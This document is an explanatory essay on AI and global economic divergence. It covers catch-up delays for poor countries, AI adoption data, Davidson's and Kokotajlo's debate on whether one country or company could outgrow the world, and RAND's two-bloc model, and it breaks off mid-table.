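| 6 months | 16 | 1 million |

The follower is two years behind in both the first row and the last. At today's pace of growth, few people would notice the resulting income gap, but in the last row it is sixteenfold.

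The ratio equals the factor by which the leader grew over the last D years. It rises while the leader's growth speeds up, stays the same while growth is steady, and falls when growth slows. If the leader stopped growing, the follower would catch up D years later.

### A delay that depends on the price of machines

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) applies this idea to the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries other than China, which it counts among the leading economies. In one of its two scenarios, AI speeds up growth in these countries as soon as it does in the leading economies. In the other, the same boost comes ten years later.

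The technical note behind the post, by Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, starts from a task model:

Y = (K ÷ f)^f × (A × L ÷ (1 − f))^(1 − f)

Here f is the share of tasks that machines do, K the stock of machines, L the number of workers and A how much each worker gets done. Machines are spread evenly over their share of the tasks and workers over the rest. As f rises, so does the exponent on K, so the returns to adding machines diminish more slowly. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, so partial automation raises output more in this equation than in Jones and Tonetti's model.

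Firms give a task to a machine once the machine is cheaper than a person. Coefficient Giving imagines a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. In Seattle the worker costs $65,000, so the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000 and the robot would lose the employer $48,000. A firm there has to wait for the price to fall, and the wait is

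D = time machine costs take to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

The cost disadvantage is how many times more expensive machines are, relative to workers doing the same work, in the poor country than in the leading one. Based on wages alone, it is about 32 in this example, so machine costs would have to halve five times to offset it, which takes 15 years if they halve every three years. But Latham-Proença notes that a worker in a poor country usually gets less done as well as earning less. If the robot could replace three workers in Lilongwe, the disadvantage would be about 11 and the delay about ten years. Expensive loans, power cuts and a shortage of engineers would raise both.

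### The central scenario

In the central scenario, machines take over all the remaining human work in the leading economies within 15 years, and growth there rises from 2% to 18% a year. Latham-Proença took the 18% from a simulation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, not from the task equation, and drew a smooth path between the two rates. He calls the 18% a benchmark rather than an estimate. The 15 years is also a judgement, allowing a few years for software and research and roughly another decade for factories, power and everything else that changes slowly.

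Once both paths have the full boost, the gap settles at

income without the delay ÷ income with it = e^(B × D)

where B is what AI adds to yearly growth. With 16 percentage points and ten years, this comes to 4.95. It is the fixed-delay formula in another form, since an extra 16% a year doubles income every 4.3 years.

After 25 years, average incomes in developing countries are about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay, but still well above where they started. Starting from $4,200 a person, the model's equations give roughly $22,000 with the delay and $108,000 without it, compared with about $7,800 without AI. Late adopters therefore do very well by past standards. The fivefold loss is relative to an unlikely future in which robots and power stations spread across Malawi as early as they do across California.

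The income gap between rich and poor countries widens by a factor of about 4.4, rather than 5, because poor countries in the model grow somewhat faster from other causes.

The result moves a great deal with the assumptions. The table changes one at a time and applies the same formula.

| Assumption | Central value | Changed to | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | – | – | 5.0 |
| Delay | 10 years | 5 years | 2.2 |
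| Delay | 10 years | 20 years | 25 |
| Remaining tasks automated | 100% | 75% | 2.7 |
| Remaining tasks automated | 100% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Growth under full automation | 18% | 10% | 2.2 |
| Growth under full automation | 18% | 30% | 16 |

If AI raised growth only to 4.5%, the middle of Moll and Imas's baseline range, a ten-year delay would leave an income gap of 28%. The fivefold gap therefore depends on explosive growth.

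The length of the takeoff isn't in the formula, so it doesn't affect the final size of the gap. It does affect when the gap opens, and therefore how many years people in the follower economy live with it. If machine costs fall faster, the takeoff and the delay both shorten in the same proportion. Costs that halved every year and a half would cut the delay from ten years to five, and the gap would settle at 2.2 instead of 5. This makes very fast growth less likely to coincide with a long delay, the combination that produces the largest gaps in the first table. But it does so only to the extent that price is what holds the follower back, because cheaper robots elsewhere don't speed up the construction of power lines or ports.

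### How late poor countries have been

Latham-Proença takes evidence on the delay from Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who estimated how 25 technologies spread through 139 countries. They counted the years from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, so even the quickest countries have a lag.

| Technology | Quick adopters | Slow adopters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 3 years | 9 years | 6 years |
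| Personal computers | 11 years | 17 years | 6 years |
| Mobile phones | 11 years | 19 years | 8 years |

The quick and slow adopters here are the 10th and 90th percentiles. Older technologies took far longer. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) says the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Its internet figure is much longer than Comin and Mestieri's, which suggests that these estimates depend heavily on what counts as arrival.

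Arrival lags have shrunk for two centuries, but the gap in how heavily countries use a technology after it arrives has grown. On average, non-Western countries use a technology 47% as intensively as Western ones. Comin and Mestieri attribute most of the divergence in incomes since the mid-1800s to this growing gap in use. Britain was about five times as rich as Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as rich now, even though Mali got its first engines and telephones long ago.

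Latham-Proença therefore estimates a ten-year delay by taking six to eight years for the machines to arrive and adding a few because they are used less heavily at first. He also considers 15 or 20 years a serious possibility. Adding years for lighter use is only a rough approximation, because never using machines as heavily as the leader is different from doing so later.

### Who uses AI now

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The estimates use data on Microsoft's own software, adjusted for differences between countries. The first two rows below come from Microsoft (2026), and the third comes from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the following quarter. The Global North and South are, loosely, the richer and poorer parts of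 the world.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap is widening in percentage points, as news reports stress, but the ratio between the North and the South has barely moved, so use is growing at about the same percentage rate in both. If the South keeps adding just under three points a year, it will reach 22.9% in late 2028, more than three years after the North did.

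A country can also lead in inventing AI but trail in using it. About 70% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 64% in Singapore use AI, compared with 33% in the United States, which ranks 21st.

AI use in the poorest countries is lower than the averages suggest. Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), using another measure, found usage of 0.7% in low-income countries and that a country's GDP per person strongly predicts how fast adoption grows. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity and an internet connection. Use is also low where people mostly speak languages with little written material online, as in Malawi and Laos, even after allowing for income and internet access.

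These figures are weak evidence about production, because someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as a manager who uses one to run a factory.

### The case for a shorter delay

Software costs almost nothing to copy and needs no shipping. Middle-income countries made up half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, according to the World Bank, whereas every earlier general-purpose technology took decades to reach them. Nicolas cites estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling about tenfold a year. At that rate, the delay formula implies that a country with a tenfold cost disadvantage would wait one year for AI, compared with ten years for machinery whose cost halves every three years.

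AI could also supply the know-how whose absence slowed the spread of earlier technologies. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a Nigerian firm that struggles to run a chemical plant because it can't find enough chemical engineers. The firm might now ask an AI model instead. The World Bank is hopeful for similar reasons, and reports that farmers already use AI weather forecasts in places with few agricultural experts. But it says gains will come slowly without reliable infrastructure, good schools and data in local languages.

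This argument is strong only for office work. Much of Mali's output comes from farming and mining, so software that arrives in a year can do less of the work there than in a country with many banks and law firms. The physical work needs machines, which arrive after the longer delay.

Copying is also harder when the owner doesn't permit it. Leicht recounts in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that Anthropic first released Claude Mythos 5 to a short list of organisations, none of them outside the United States, and that by late May 2026 a handful of American firms officially had a two-month head start. At present growth rates, a two-month lead amounts to about half a percent of output, but if output doubled every six months, it would amount to 26%. Leicht thinks a short lag could matter sooner in fields where one side's AI competes directly with another's, such as trading and cyberwarfare, because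 being good in absolute terms doesn't help much there.

He worries most about middle-sized rich countries that shut out American AI to protect their own. South Korea and Taiwan once sheltered their industries and then successfully rejoined world markets, but they were growing faster than everyone else at the time. A country that shelters itself while the leader accelerates finds it harder to rejoin each year.

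### Losing the cheap-labour route

Poor countries have usually become rich by selling what low-paid workers make. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* points out that clothing was the first step for Britain and for almost every country that industrialised later, because making it takes many workers and fairly simple machines. Countries that started later grew rich faster, Korea faster than Japan and China faster than Korea, partly because they could sell to customers who were already rich. But buyers don't care who makes their clothes, so if robots can make them for less, buyers will switch to clothes made by robots.

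There isn't much evidence today that a robot could undercut a garment worker in a poor country at sewing. But Binder's calculations are for a robot that costs $30,000 and does the work of four people. If such a robot could be built, it would pay for itself in under four years even at Lilongwe wages, leaving aside power and repairs.

The route would stay open for some time after robots become cheaper than American workers. Suppose a country's tenfold cost disadvantage consists of labour that is five times cheaper and machines that are twice as expensive, with machine costs halving every three years. Robots abroad then undercut its workers about seven years after they undercut American ones, and local firms find robots worth buying three years after that. For the first seven years the country can still export on low wages, and it may gain orders if AI makes customers richer. For the next three,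 neither its workers nor its machines can compete with robots abroad.

The three-year delay could be much longer, because countries pay for machinery with export earnings. In a comment that Coefficient Giving published with the post, Rasmus Andersen objects that countries that adopted a technology late often never finished adopting it. He says the few that caught up started with low wages, sold abroad and reinvested what they earned. If machines take the low-wage work first, a country may be unable to afford to start adopting them, so the delay would not be fixed. The post acknowledges that its model is probably too optimistic on this point.

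Poor countries would still have minerals to sell, and perhaps tourism, but The Argument expects minerals to be a weak substitute. An automated mine needs a government permit but no workers, so whoever holds power could keep the proceeds, and others would have a strong reason to fight for power. The same article acknowledges that cheap AI might let poor countries build industries for their own customers without first earning foreign currency to pay for expertise. Another reader imagined villages pooling money for one robot and using its earnings to buy the next. At the growth rates in von Neumann's model, even a tiny investment would multiply quickly, provided the village could get electricity and parts.

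This whole argument depends on capable robots. Coefficient Giving accepts that if AI automates only mental work, its main point becomes much less important, because countries with many young workers could then specialise in making physical goods.

### When the leader slows down

A gap caused only by delay closes on its own if AI's boost to growth is temporary, because the follower still has ten years of fast growth left when the leader returns to ordinary growth. In the central scenario, a fivefold gap would shrink to 2.2-fold after five years and disappear after ten. People there would still have lived through decades of lower income. Coefficient Giving values getting the boost one year sooner at $42.6 trillion, more than a third of the world's yearly output.

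If growth instead stays at 18% everywhere, the income gap stays fivefold. To close it, followers would have to grow faster than the leader. Latham-Proença thinks that would require growth to depend more on ideas, which anyone can copy, than on machines, which have owners and must be delivered.

A difference in how far automation goes is worse than a delay. If machines eventually do all the work in the leading country but only three-quarters of the remaining human work in the follower, the leader grows at 18% and the follower at 12% in the model. The gap would then double about every 12 years for as long as those rates lasted, even if both countries started automating on the same day. Comin and Mestieri's finding about intensity of use makes this case the more worrying of the two.

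A late adopter that matched the leader's GDP per person could still have lower incomes if foreigners owned much of its capital. If capital earned 90% of income and foreigners owned half of the capital, 45% of the income produced in the country would go to people abroad.

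## Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A late adopter falls further behind as long as the leader's growth keeps speeding up. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of world output just by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking international rules. He calls the essay speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly.

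The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. Most discussion of such a lead concerns weapons, but Davidson thinks a large enough economy might also provide one.

### Why the growth has to accelerate

Davidson's argument requires more than fast growth, because two countries that grow at the same steady percentage rate keep the same relative sizes, however high the rate. The US economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and it still would be if both doubled every year.

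His first premise is that growth would become super-exponential once machines could do all the work, because output could buy more workers, who would produce more output. (He acknowledges that most economists don't expect much acceleration.) He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that is eight times as large grows eight times as fast.

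If two economies start at sizes 8 and 1, the larger one has grown tenfold, to 80, when 1 − 8kt falls to 0.1, at kt = 0.1125. By then the smaller one has reached 1 ÷ (1 − 0.1125), or about 1.13. The ratio between them has risen from 8 to about 71.

| Growth of the larger economy | Its size | Size of the smaller one | Ratio | Larger one's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 8 | 1 | 8 | 89% |
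| 2-fold | 16 | 1.07 | 15 | 94% |
| 10-fold | 80 | 1.13 | 71 | 98.6% |
| 100-fold | 800 | 1.14 | 701 | 99.9% |

The larger economy becomes infinite when kt reaches 0.125, and by then the smaller one has grown by only a seventh. Real growth would have to stop before then, and the final ratio between the two economies depends on when it stops.

The smaller economy again follows the same curve as the larger one after a fixed delay. Davidson uses this delay to work out how fast growth must become. If the leader is 50% larger and both countries grow at 3% a year, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large as the follower. The second premise is therefore that output will eventually double every couple of years or faster. By Binder's calculations, automated industry could grow that fast. Davidson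 also finds it plausible that, at the limits of technology, output could double in weeks.

The equation has a third premise, that each country's growth depends only on its own output. This isn't true today. According to Angus Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), Norway's economy grew by 3.3% a year between 1973 and 2001 and the American economy by 2.9%, although the American economy was more than 70 times as large throughout.

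### Trade, and the need for more than half

Norway can keep up because it buys from other countries and learns from them. Davidson accepts that a bloc of countries that trade freely grows as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off while everyone else went on trading, the rest of the world would be the larger economy. According to the equation, the US share of world output would fall below 5% by the time the other countries had grown tenfold.

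A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. The next table uses the same equation to show how much a bloc would have to grow to produce 99% of world output.

| Starting share of world output | Growth needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|
| 50.5% | 4,900-fold |
| 60% | 196-fold |
| 72% | 59-fold |
| 89% | 14-fold |

The first row is the United States and its allies today, on Davidson's figures: 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for the United Kingdom, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. Together they have just over half, but they would probably run out of land before growing 4,900-fold, because Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth's built-up area could grow only about a hundredfold. So although a bare majority is enough in the equation, the leader would probably need to get well above half before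 cutting the others off.

Davidson doubts that the United States, starting with 25% of world output, could outgrow the rest of the world by bargaining with other countries. If talks failed and the other countries kept trading among themselves, the US share would shrink towards zero, so the United States would have little to threaten them with. A deal that kept every country's share constant would also seem fair to most of them.

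### Britain's rise as a guide

Davidson uses the Industrial Revolution to estimate how much a lead in AI might raise the US share of world output without any bargaining. Britain's share rose about eightfold, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Multiplying the current US share of 25% by eight would give an impossible 200%, so he multiplies the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's instead. That ratio would rise from 1 to 3 today to 8 to 3, giving the United States 72% of world output. By the same calculation, China's share would rise from about a fifth to two-thirds.

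The result depends heavily on the starting date, and 1500 is more than two centuries before Britain's first cotton mills. The table shows the same calculation with Maddison's figures, ending in 1870, when Britain's share was 9.0%, the highest at any of his dates.

| Counting from | Britain's share then | Rise in its ratio to the rest of the world by 1870 | US share after the same rise |
|---|---|---|---|
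| 1500 | 1.1% | 8.6-fold | 74% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 3.3-fold | 53% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 1.8-fold | 38% |

The 1820 row leaves out the early decades of industry, so 1700 is probably the fairest starting point. From there the United States would only just pass half, and by the previous table it would then have a very long way to go. (Maddison warns that his figures before 1820 involve more conjecture than the later ones.)

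Population growth accounts for about half of Britain's rise since 1500, as its share of world population rose from 0.9% to 2.5%. This doesn't necessarily count against Davidson's argument, since a country could add machine workers much faster than Britain added people.

Britain's later history is less encouraging for a would-be leader. It never came close to producing half of world output. Even counting India, which it ruled, its share was 21% in 1870. It had a larger share of world industrial production, but that share fell from 32% in 1870 to 14% just before the First World War, according to the lecture notes *World Capitalism*. The United States, which began by copying Britain, increased its share of world output more than Britain had, from 1.8% in 1820 to 18.9% in 1913 and 27.3% in 1950.

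*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, also examines whether AI will separate leading countries from the rest as industrialization once did. It reports private AI investment of $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China in 2024, though it also cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending for 2025. Davidson's argument depends on AI that can do every human task, a case the council mostly sets aside.

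### Could the leader manage alone?

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could produce advanced chips.

Davidson doesn't find this objection convincing. If the United States had more than half of world output, and a sudden break in trade cut every country's output to a third, the US share would stay the same and the country could still outgrow the others. Recovering from a threefold loss takes a little over one and a half doublings. That is about 36 years at the present pace of world growth, but 19 months if output doubled every year and seven weeks if it doubled every month. The United States could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell, or use the threat of withdrawal to get a trade deal that left it free to pull ahead.

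The argument's weak point is its assumption that both sides would lose the same share of their output. If a country with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its production while the others lost half of theirs, its share would fall to 50%. Which side lost more would depend on where the irreplaceable suppliers were, and many of the chip industry's suppliers are currently outside the United States.

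### Copying what the leader invents

Davidson takes diffusion much more seriously, and says it is the part of the essay he is least certain about. The leader has to invent each new technology, but others can often copy it, as Japan and China did while catching up. If a company sells access to its AI, foreigners can train their own models on its answers. If it sells robots or chips, they can buy and reverse-engineer them.

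A rough way to add copying to the equation is to make each country's growth depend on its own output plus some fraction of the other's. Without copying, the ratio in the example with economies of 8 and 1 reached 71 by the time the larger one had grown tenfold. It reaches only 22 if half of the other country's output counts and 9.6 if nine-tenths counts, and it stays at 8 if all of it counts. Diffusion would therefore have to be nearly complete to stop the gap from widening, unless copying were easier than inventing, as it was for Japan and China.

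A government that wanted its country to outgrow the world would have to block many sales that its own companies wanted to make. A firm that sells a robot abroad gets the full price, but the sale also teaches foreigners how robots work, and the firm bears almost none of the resulting harm to its country. Blocking such sales would make the country poorer for a time but raise its share of world output. Davidson tentatively expects a lot of diffusion by default, partly because American AI companies would compete to direct foreign factories, as in his German example.

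Davidson describes two situations in which a government might make the effort anyway. One is a coup by a small group that uses obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. The other, which he thinks more likely, is that the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could lead its own bloc if it were ahead in AI.

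US policy in 2026 partly limits the spread of AI technology and partly promotes it. The United States restricts chip sales to China and has formed a partnership on AI supply chains, called Pax Silica, whose members range from Japan to Qatar. But the Council of Economic Advisers describes the administration's plan as "establishing global dominance through technology exports". Exports earn money and influence but also spread the technology.

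Current AI spreads quickly even though about three-quarters of its computing power is in the United States. The council cites Microsoft's finding that the best models from seven countries were within 11 months of one another. Capital Economics wrote in October 2026 that the gap in computing capacity between China and the United States could widen further, but Chinese models were likely to remain competitive.

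### Kokotajlo's reply: copying at human speed

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that Davidson overestimates the diffusion of technology because people copy it at human speed. Suppose engineers need a year to buy a new machine, take it apart and learn to make it. If the leader's technology is advancing at a hundred times the normal pace, the leader makes a century of ordinary progress in that year, and the copy is obsolete before anyone can sell it. Kokotajlo also expects fewer leaks, because AI systems would hold the secrets, leaving no employees for a rival to recruit as spies. He thinks even a small country might outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

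Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too. If AI makes invention a hundred times faster, it ought to speed up copying at least as much, since a copier starts with extra clues. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be nearly right if Germany, France and Brazil had AI as good as the leader's, but he doesn't expect them to get it in time. In his scenario, a project six months behind might do research about a hundred times more slowly than the leader.

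Davidson conceded that Germany might then be too slow. But he expects the rapid progress in software to end eventually, leaving Germany with AI about as good as the leader's, perhaps with years of industrial growth still to come. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how fast factories can multiply during those six months. A six-month head start would make the leader's stock of physical capital 41% larger than it would otherwise be if capital doubles once a year, and 64 times as large if it doubles every month. Binder's estimates are much closer to the first case, so they support Davidson's view, at least for the early years.

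Kokotajlo has changed his mind about a related argument before. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he supposed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times faster. He put the chance that a single project would become able to take over the world at more than 30%. He argued that leaks and spying would hardly speed up. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

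In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that nobody else knows and its rivals find ten a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If everyone starts to find ideas ten times as fast, the same 30 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead, and it would need 300 to stay three years ahead.

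This correction matters most when the leader produces only a small part of the world's new ideas. He compares that case to two accelerating cars with the same strong wind behind them. If the leader makes most of the progress itself, as a country with the only superintelligent AI might, its lead in time need not shrink. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. His reply to Davidson is therefore strong if one country's AI is far better than anything others can buy or build, but much weaker if several developers remain only months apart, as in 2026.

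Kokotajlo's 2019 post also supports Davidson on one point, that an AI project could protect its technology better than England did. As he recalled, England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise anyway. He thought an AI project could keep more secret because whole economies leak far more than projects do. But a country that wants to outgrow the world has to use its inventions throughout a whole economy.

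### Who would the bloc exclude next?

Davidson's last objection is that people may choose not to form a bloc because some of its members could later outgrow the rest. If 100 people each control 1% of the economy, and 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25.

He suggests that they might start anyway, either taking the risk or using AI to make binding promises not to split again. He finds two other reasons more convincing. A shared ideology, such as support for democracy, might unite the bloc against outsiders without giving its members a reason to exclude one another. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

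The second of these doesn't help an alliance. By Davidson's figures, the United States and its allies produce 50.5% of world output, and the United States alone produces 25%, just under half of the bloc's total. If AI raised the American share even slightly, the United States could outgrow its allies as soon as the bloc had outgrown the rest of the world. Allies would have to trust American promises or ideals, and some might decide it was safer to keep trading with outsiders.

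### Unclaimed resources in space

A country could also raise its share of world output by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Davidson mentions the high seas, but his main example is the sun. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so if materials were not a limit, an economy that captured the rest could be about a billion times larger, which is 30 more doublings.

Expanding into space might not make any country more dominant. If countries take space resources in proportion to their economies, a country with 60% of world output gets 60% of the sunlight. Rivals who understood the stakes would also try hard to stop it from taking more. But the leading country's share could be much larger if the first to arrive could keep whatever it reached. If machinery in space doubled every month, a country six months ahead would have 64 times as much as the next, or about 98% of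 their combined total. Davidson considers such a winner-takes-all race plausible but doesn't try to settle whether it would happen.

Davidson is more confident that space could make an existing lead permanent. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because it has better technology. As technology approaches its limits, the leader stops improving and the others catch up. But if the country takes 90% of the solar system's resources while it is still ahead, it keeps them after everyone has the same technology.

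A country that outgrew the rest of the world might still be unable to dominate it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that the US economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't impose its will on either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. Outgrowing the rest of the world would probably also bring a country better weapons and defences, which might undermine nuclear deterrence. But its dominance would then come from military technology, and other countries might act before they lost their deterrent.

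### Could one company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. He thinks this is unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might gain one by automating its own research before anyone else, and then protect its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors. With that monopoly, it would control nearly all of the world's mental work.

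The company would still need factories, mines and machines. The world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, assuming it equals four years of world output, so no company could buy more than a small part of it. The company would have to build its own before a competitor caught up in AI. Davidson generously assumes that it acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months left. To pass $400 trillion in that time, its capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion.

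| Time for the company's capital to double | Its capital after nine months |
|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion |
| 6 weeks | about $91 trillion |
| 2 months | $23 trillion |
| 3 months | $8 trillion |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion |

The outcome is very sensitive to the doubling time. If the company's capital doubled every two months, which would be extremely fast, the company would finish with about 5% of the world's capital. Starting with more money helps little, since with $4 trillion the capital would still have to double in just under six weeks.

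Davidson would bet against a doubling time of one month soon after AI could do all human work, since he expects about a year at that stage. In a note added after publication, he says he should have started from a later point, once AI had finished rapidly improving its own software. The company would then have much better AI for designing its factories, so he now thinks its chances are higher. The doublings might also get faster as the company gained experience. If the doubling time halved with every three doublings, the first could take just over two months.

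A company could keep its technology to itself more easily than a country could, because one management decides what to sell. But it would need help from firms it didn't control. In the discussion of the essay, Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse to work with the leading AI company, wait six months and then deal with that company's nearest competitor. To avoid that delay, the leader might have to give ASML a large part of the gains. The government would also have strong reasons to step in, since a company with that much industry could turn it into military power.

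## RAND's two-bloc model: when a lead closes and when it widens

Davidson's equation leaves out copying, so he had to judge separately whether other countries would catch up that way. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, put growth and copying into the same equations in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). Sytsma models a leading bloc and a following bloc once AI can do every human job, and works out when a temporary lead closes and when it keeps widening.

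He calls a lead that widens by itself a decisive economic advantage, even if the lead is only 10%. A fivefold lead that is shrinking doesn't qualify.

### Four gaps and three equations

The model compares the two blocs on technology (how well their AI works), deployment (how much work they have it do), hardware (the chips, data centres and power that run the AI) and capital (all other equipment and buildings).

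Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice the follower's level, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times that level. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a 10% lead becomes a 21% lead and a tenfold lead becomes a hundredfold one.

Income follows from the Cobb–Douglas function, with an exponent of 0.3 on capital:

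income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

If technology and deployment together make the leader twice as productive, its income is at first 1.6 times the follower's. Investors then respond to the higher returns, and the leader builds up capital until its income is twice the follower's.

Three equations move the other gaps, where x stands for the technology gap, z for deployment, h for hardware and y for income:

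yearly change in x = φ + λ₁ × x + β × (z or h, whichever is smaller)

yearly change in z = ξ + ρ × x + λ₂ × z − τ × (z − h, if that is positive)

yearly change in h = ψ + μ × y + λ₃ × h

In the model, the leader's technology improves as the leader learns from the AI it runs, better AI finds more uses, and higher income pays for more hardware. The λ terms show how each lead changes by itself. A negative value means that the lead fades as the follower copies and catches up. Only λ₁ can be positive, which happens if better AI speeds up AI research enough to make the leader's progress self-reinforcing. The terms φ, ξ and ψ give the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and then fade away.

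| Symbol | Meaning | Range Sytsma tried |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | Self-reinforcement (+) or fading (−) of a technology lead | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | Fading of a deployment lead | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | Fading of a hardware lead | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Deployment from better technology | 0 to 1 |
| μ | Hardware bought with extra income | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | Brake when deployment outruns hardware | 0.1 to 0.9 |
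| φ, ξ, ψ | Head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |

Sytsma based the range for λ₂ on smartphones, which took four years to go from 10% to 50% of users, and the range for λ₃ on how long it takes to build data centres and chip plants. No comparable evidence exists for β and ρ, so he let them vary from no effect to a very strong one.

There are four cases, depending on how fast investment responds and whether hardware limits deployment.

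| | Hardware to spare | Hardware scarce |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast investment** | Technology and deployment raise each other | Income buys the hardware that deployment needs |
| **Slow investment** | The same loop, but the income gap opens later | The same loop, with a further delay |

An economy can move from one case to another as its hardware becomes scarce or catches up. The two columns differ more than the two rows because slow investment delays the income gap but can't stop a lead from widening.

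### The simplest test

Suppose that hardware is plentiful, the head start is over, and a technology lead fades at a rate a and a deployment lead at a rate b. A deployment gap z adds β × z to the technology gap each year, while fading removes a × x. The two balance when the technology gap is β/a times the deployment gap. By the same reasoning, a technology gap can sustain a deployment gap ρ/b times its own size. Going once round the loop therefore multiplies the lead by (β × ρ) ÷ (a × b), and the lead widens if

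β × ρ > a × b

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. If both decay rates are 0.2, their product is 0.04. Feedbacks of 0.9 each have a product of 0.81, which is larger, so the lead widens. Feedbacks of 0.1 each have a product of 0.01, which is smaller, so the lead closes. If the feedbacks were 0.2 each, the two products would be equal and the lead would stay constant.

When the two decay rates are equal, the gap eventually grows at a rate of √(β × ρ) minus the decay rate. This rate is 0.7 a year in the first example and −0.1 in the second. The table shows the leader's income as a multiple of the follower's when the leader starts with a 10% lead, split equally between technology and deployment.

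| Years | Feedbacks of 0.9 each | Feedbacks of 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 576 | 1.05 |

On the right, the gap halves about every seven years. On the left, it doubles every year. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two incomes, so each doubling squares that ratio. The leader's growth advantage therefore keeps increasing for as long as the model is run.

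### How scarce hardware protects a leader

In practice, the leader in the left column would soon run out of chips. Its deployment lead could then be no larger than its hardware lead, and a different feedback loop would take over. The leader's higher income pays for more hardware, the hardware runs more AI, and the leader learns from running it. A follower might copy the software but still lack the income to buy enough hardware to run it, and its income stays low partly because it runs so little AI.

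The test has the same form as before. A hardware gap h sustains a technology gap of β/a × h, so the income gap is (1 + β/a) × h if investment is fast. If hardware leads fade at a rate c, the lead widens when

μ × (1 + β/a) > c

With decay rates of 0.2 and β at 0.9, μ has to exceed 0.036. Sytsma ties μ to the share of output that goes into additional AI hardware each year, so this threshold corresponds to 3.6% of GDP. He considers a range from 0.3%, close to what the world spent on cloud infrastructure in 2025, to 10%, which he compares to wartime mobilisation. If β is 0.1, μ would have to be 0.13, which is above that range.

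Before running the simulations, Sytsma worked through several illustrative scenarios. The next table shows the results of the two tests for the three scenarios in which technology leads fade, and how long the gap takes to double or halve in each.

| Scenario | Decay rates | β and ρ | μ | Hardware to spare | Hardware scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.25 | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.01 | Halves in 3.9 years | Halves in 3.1 years |
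| Stable gap | 0.15 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.05 | Doubles in 5.2 years | Halves in 32 years |
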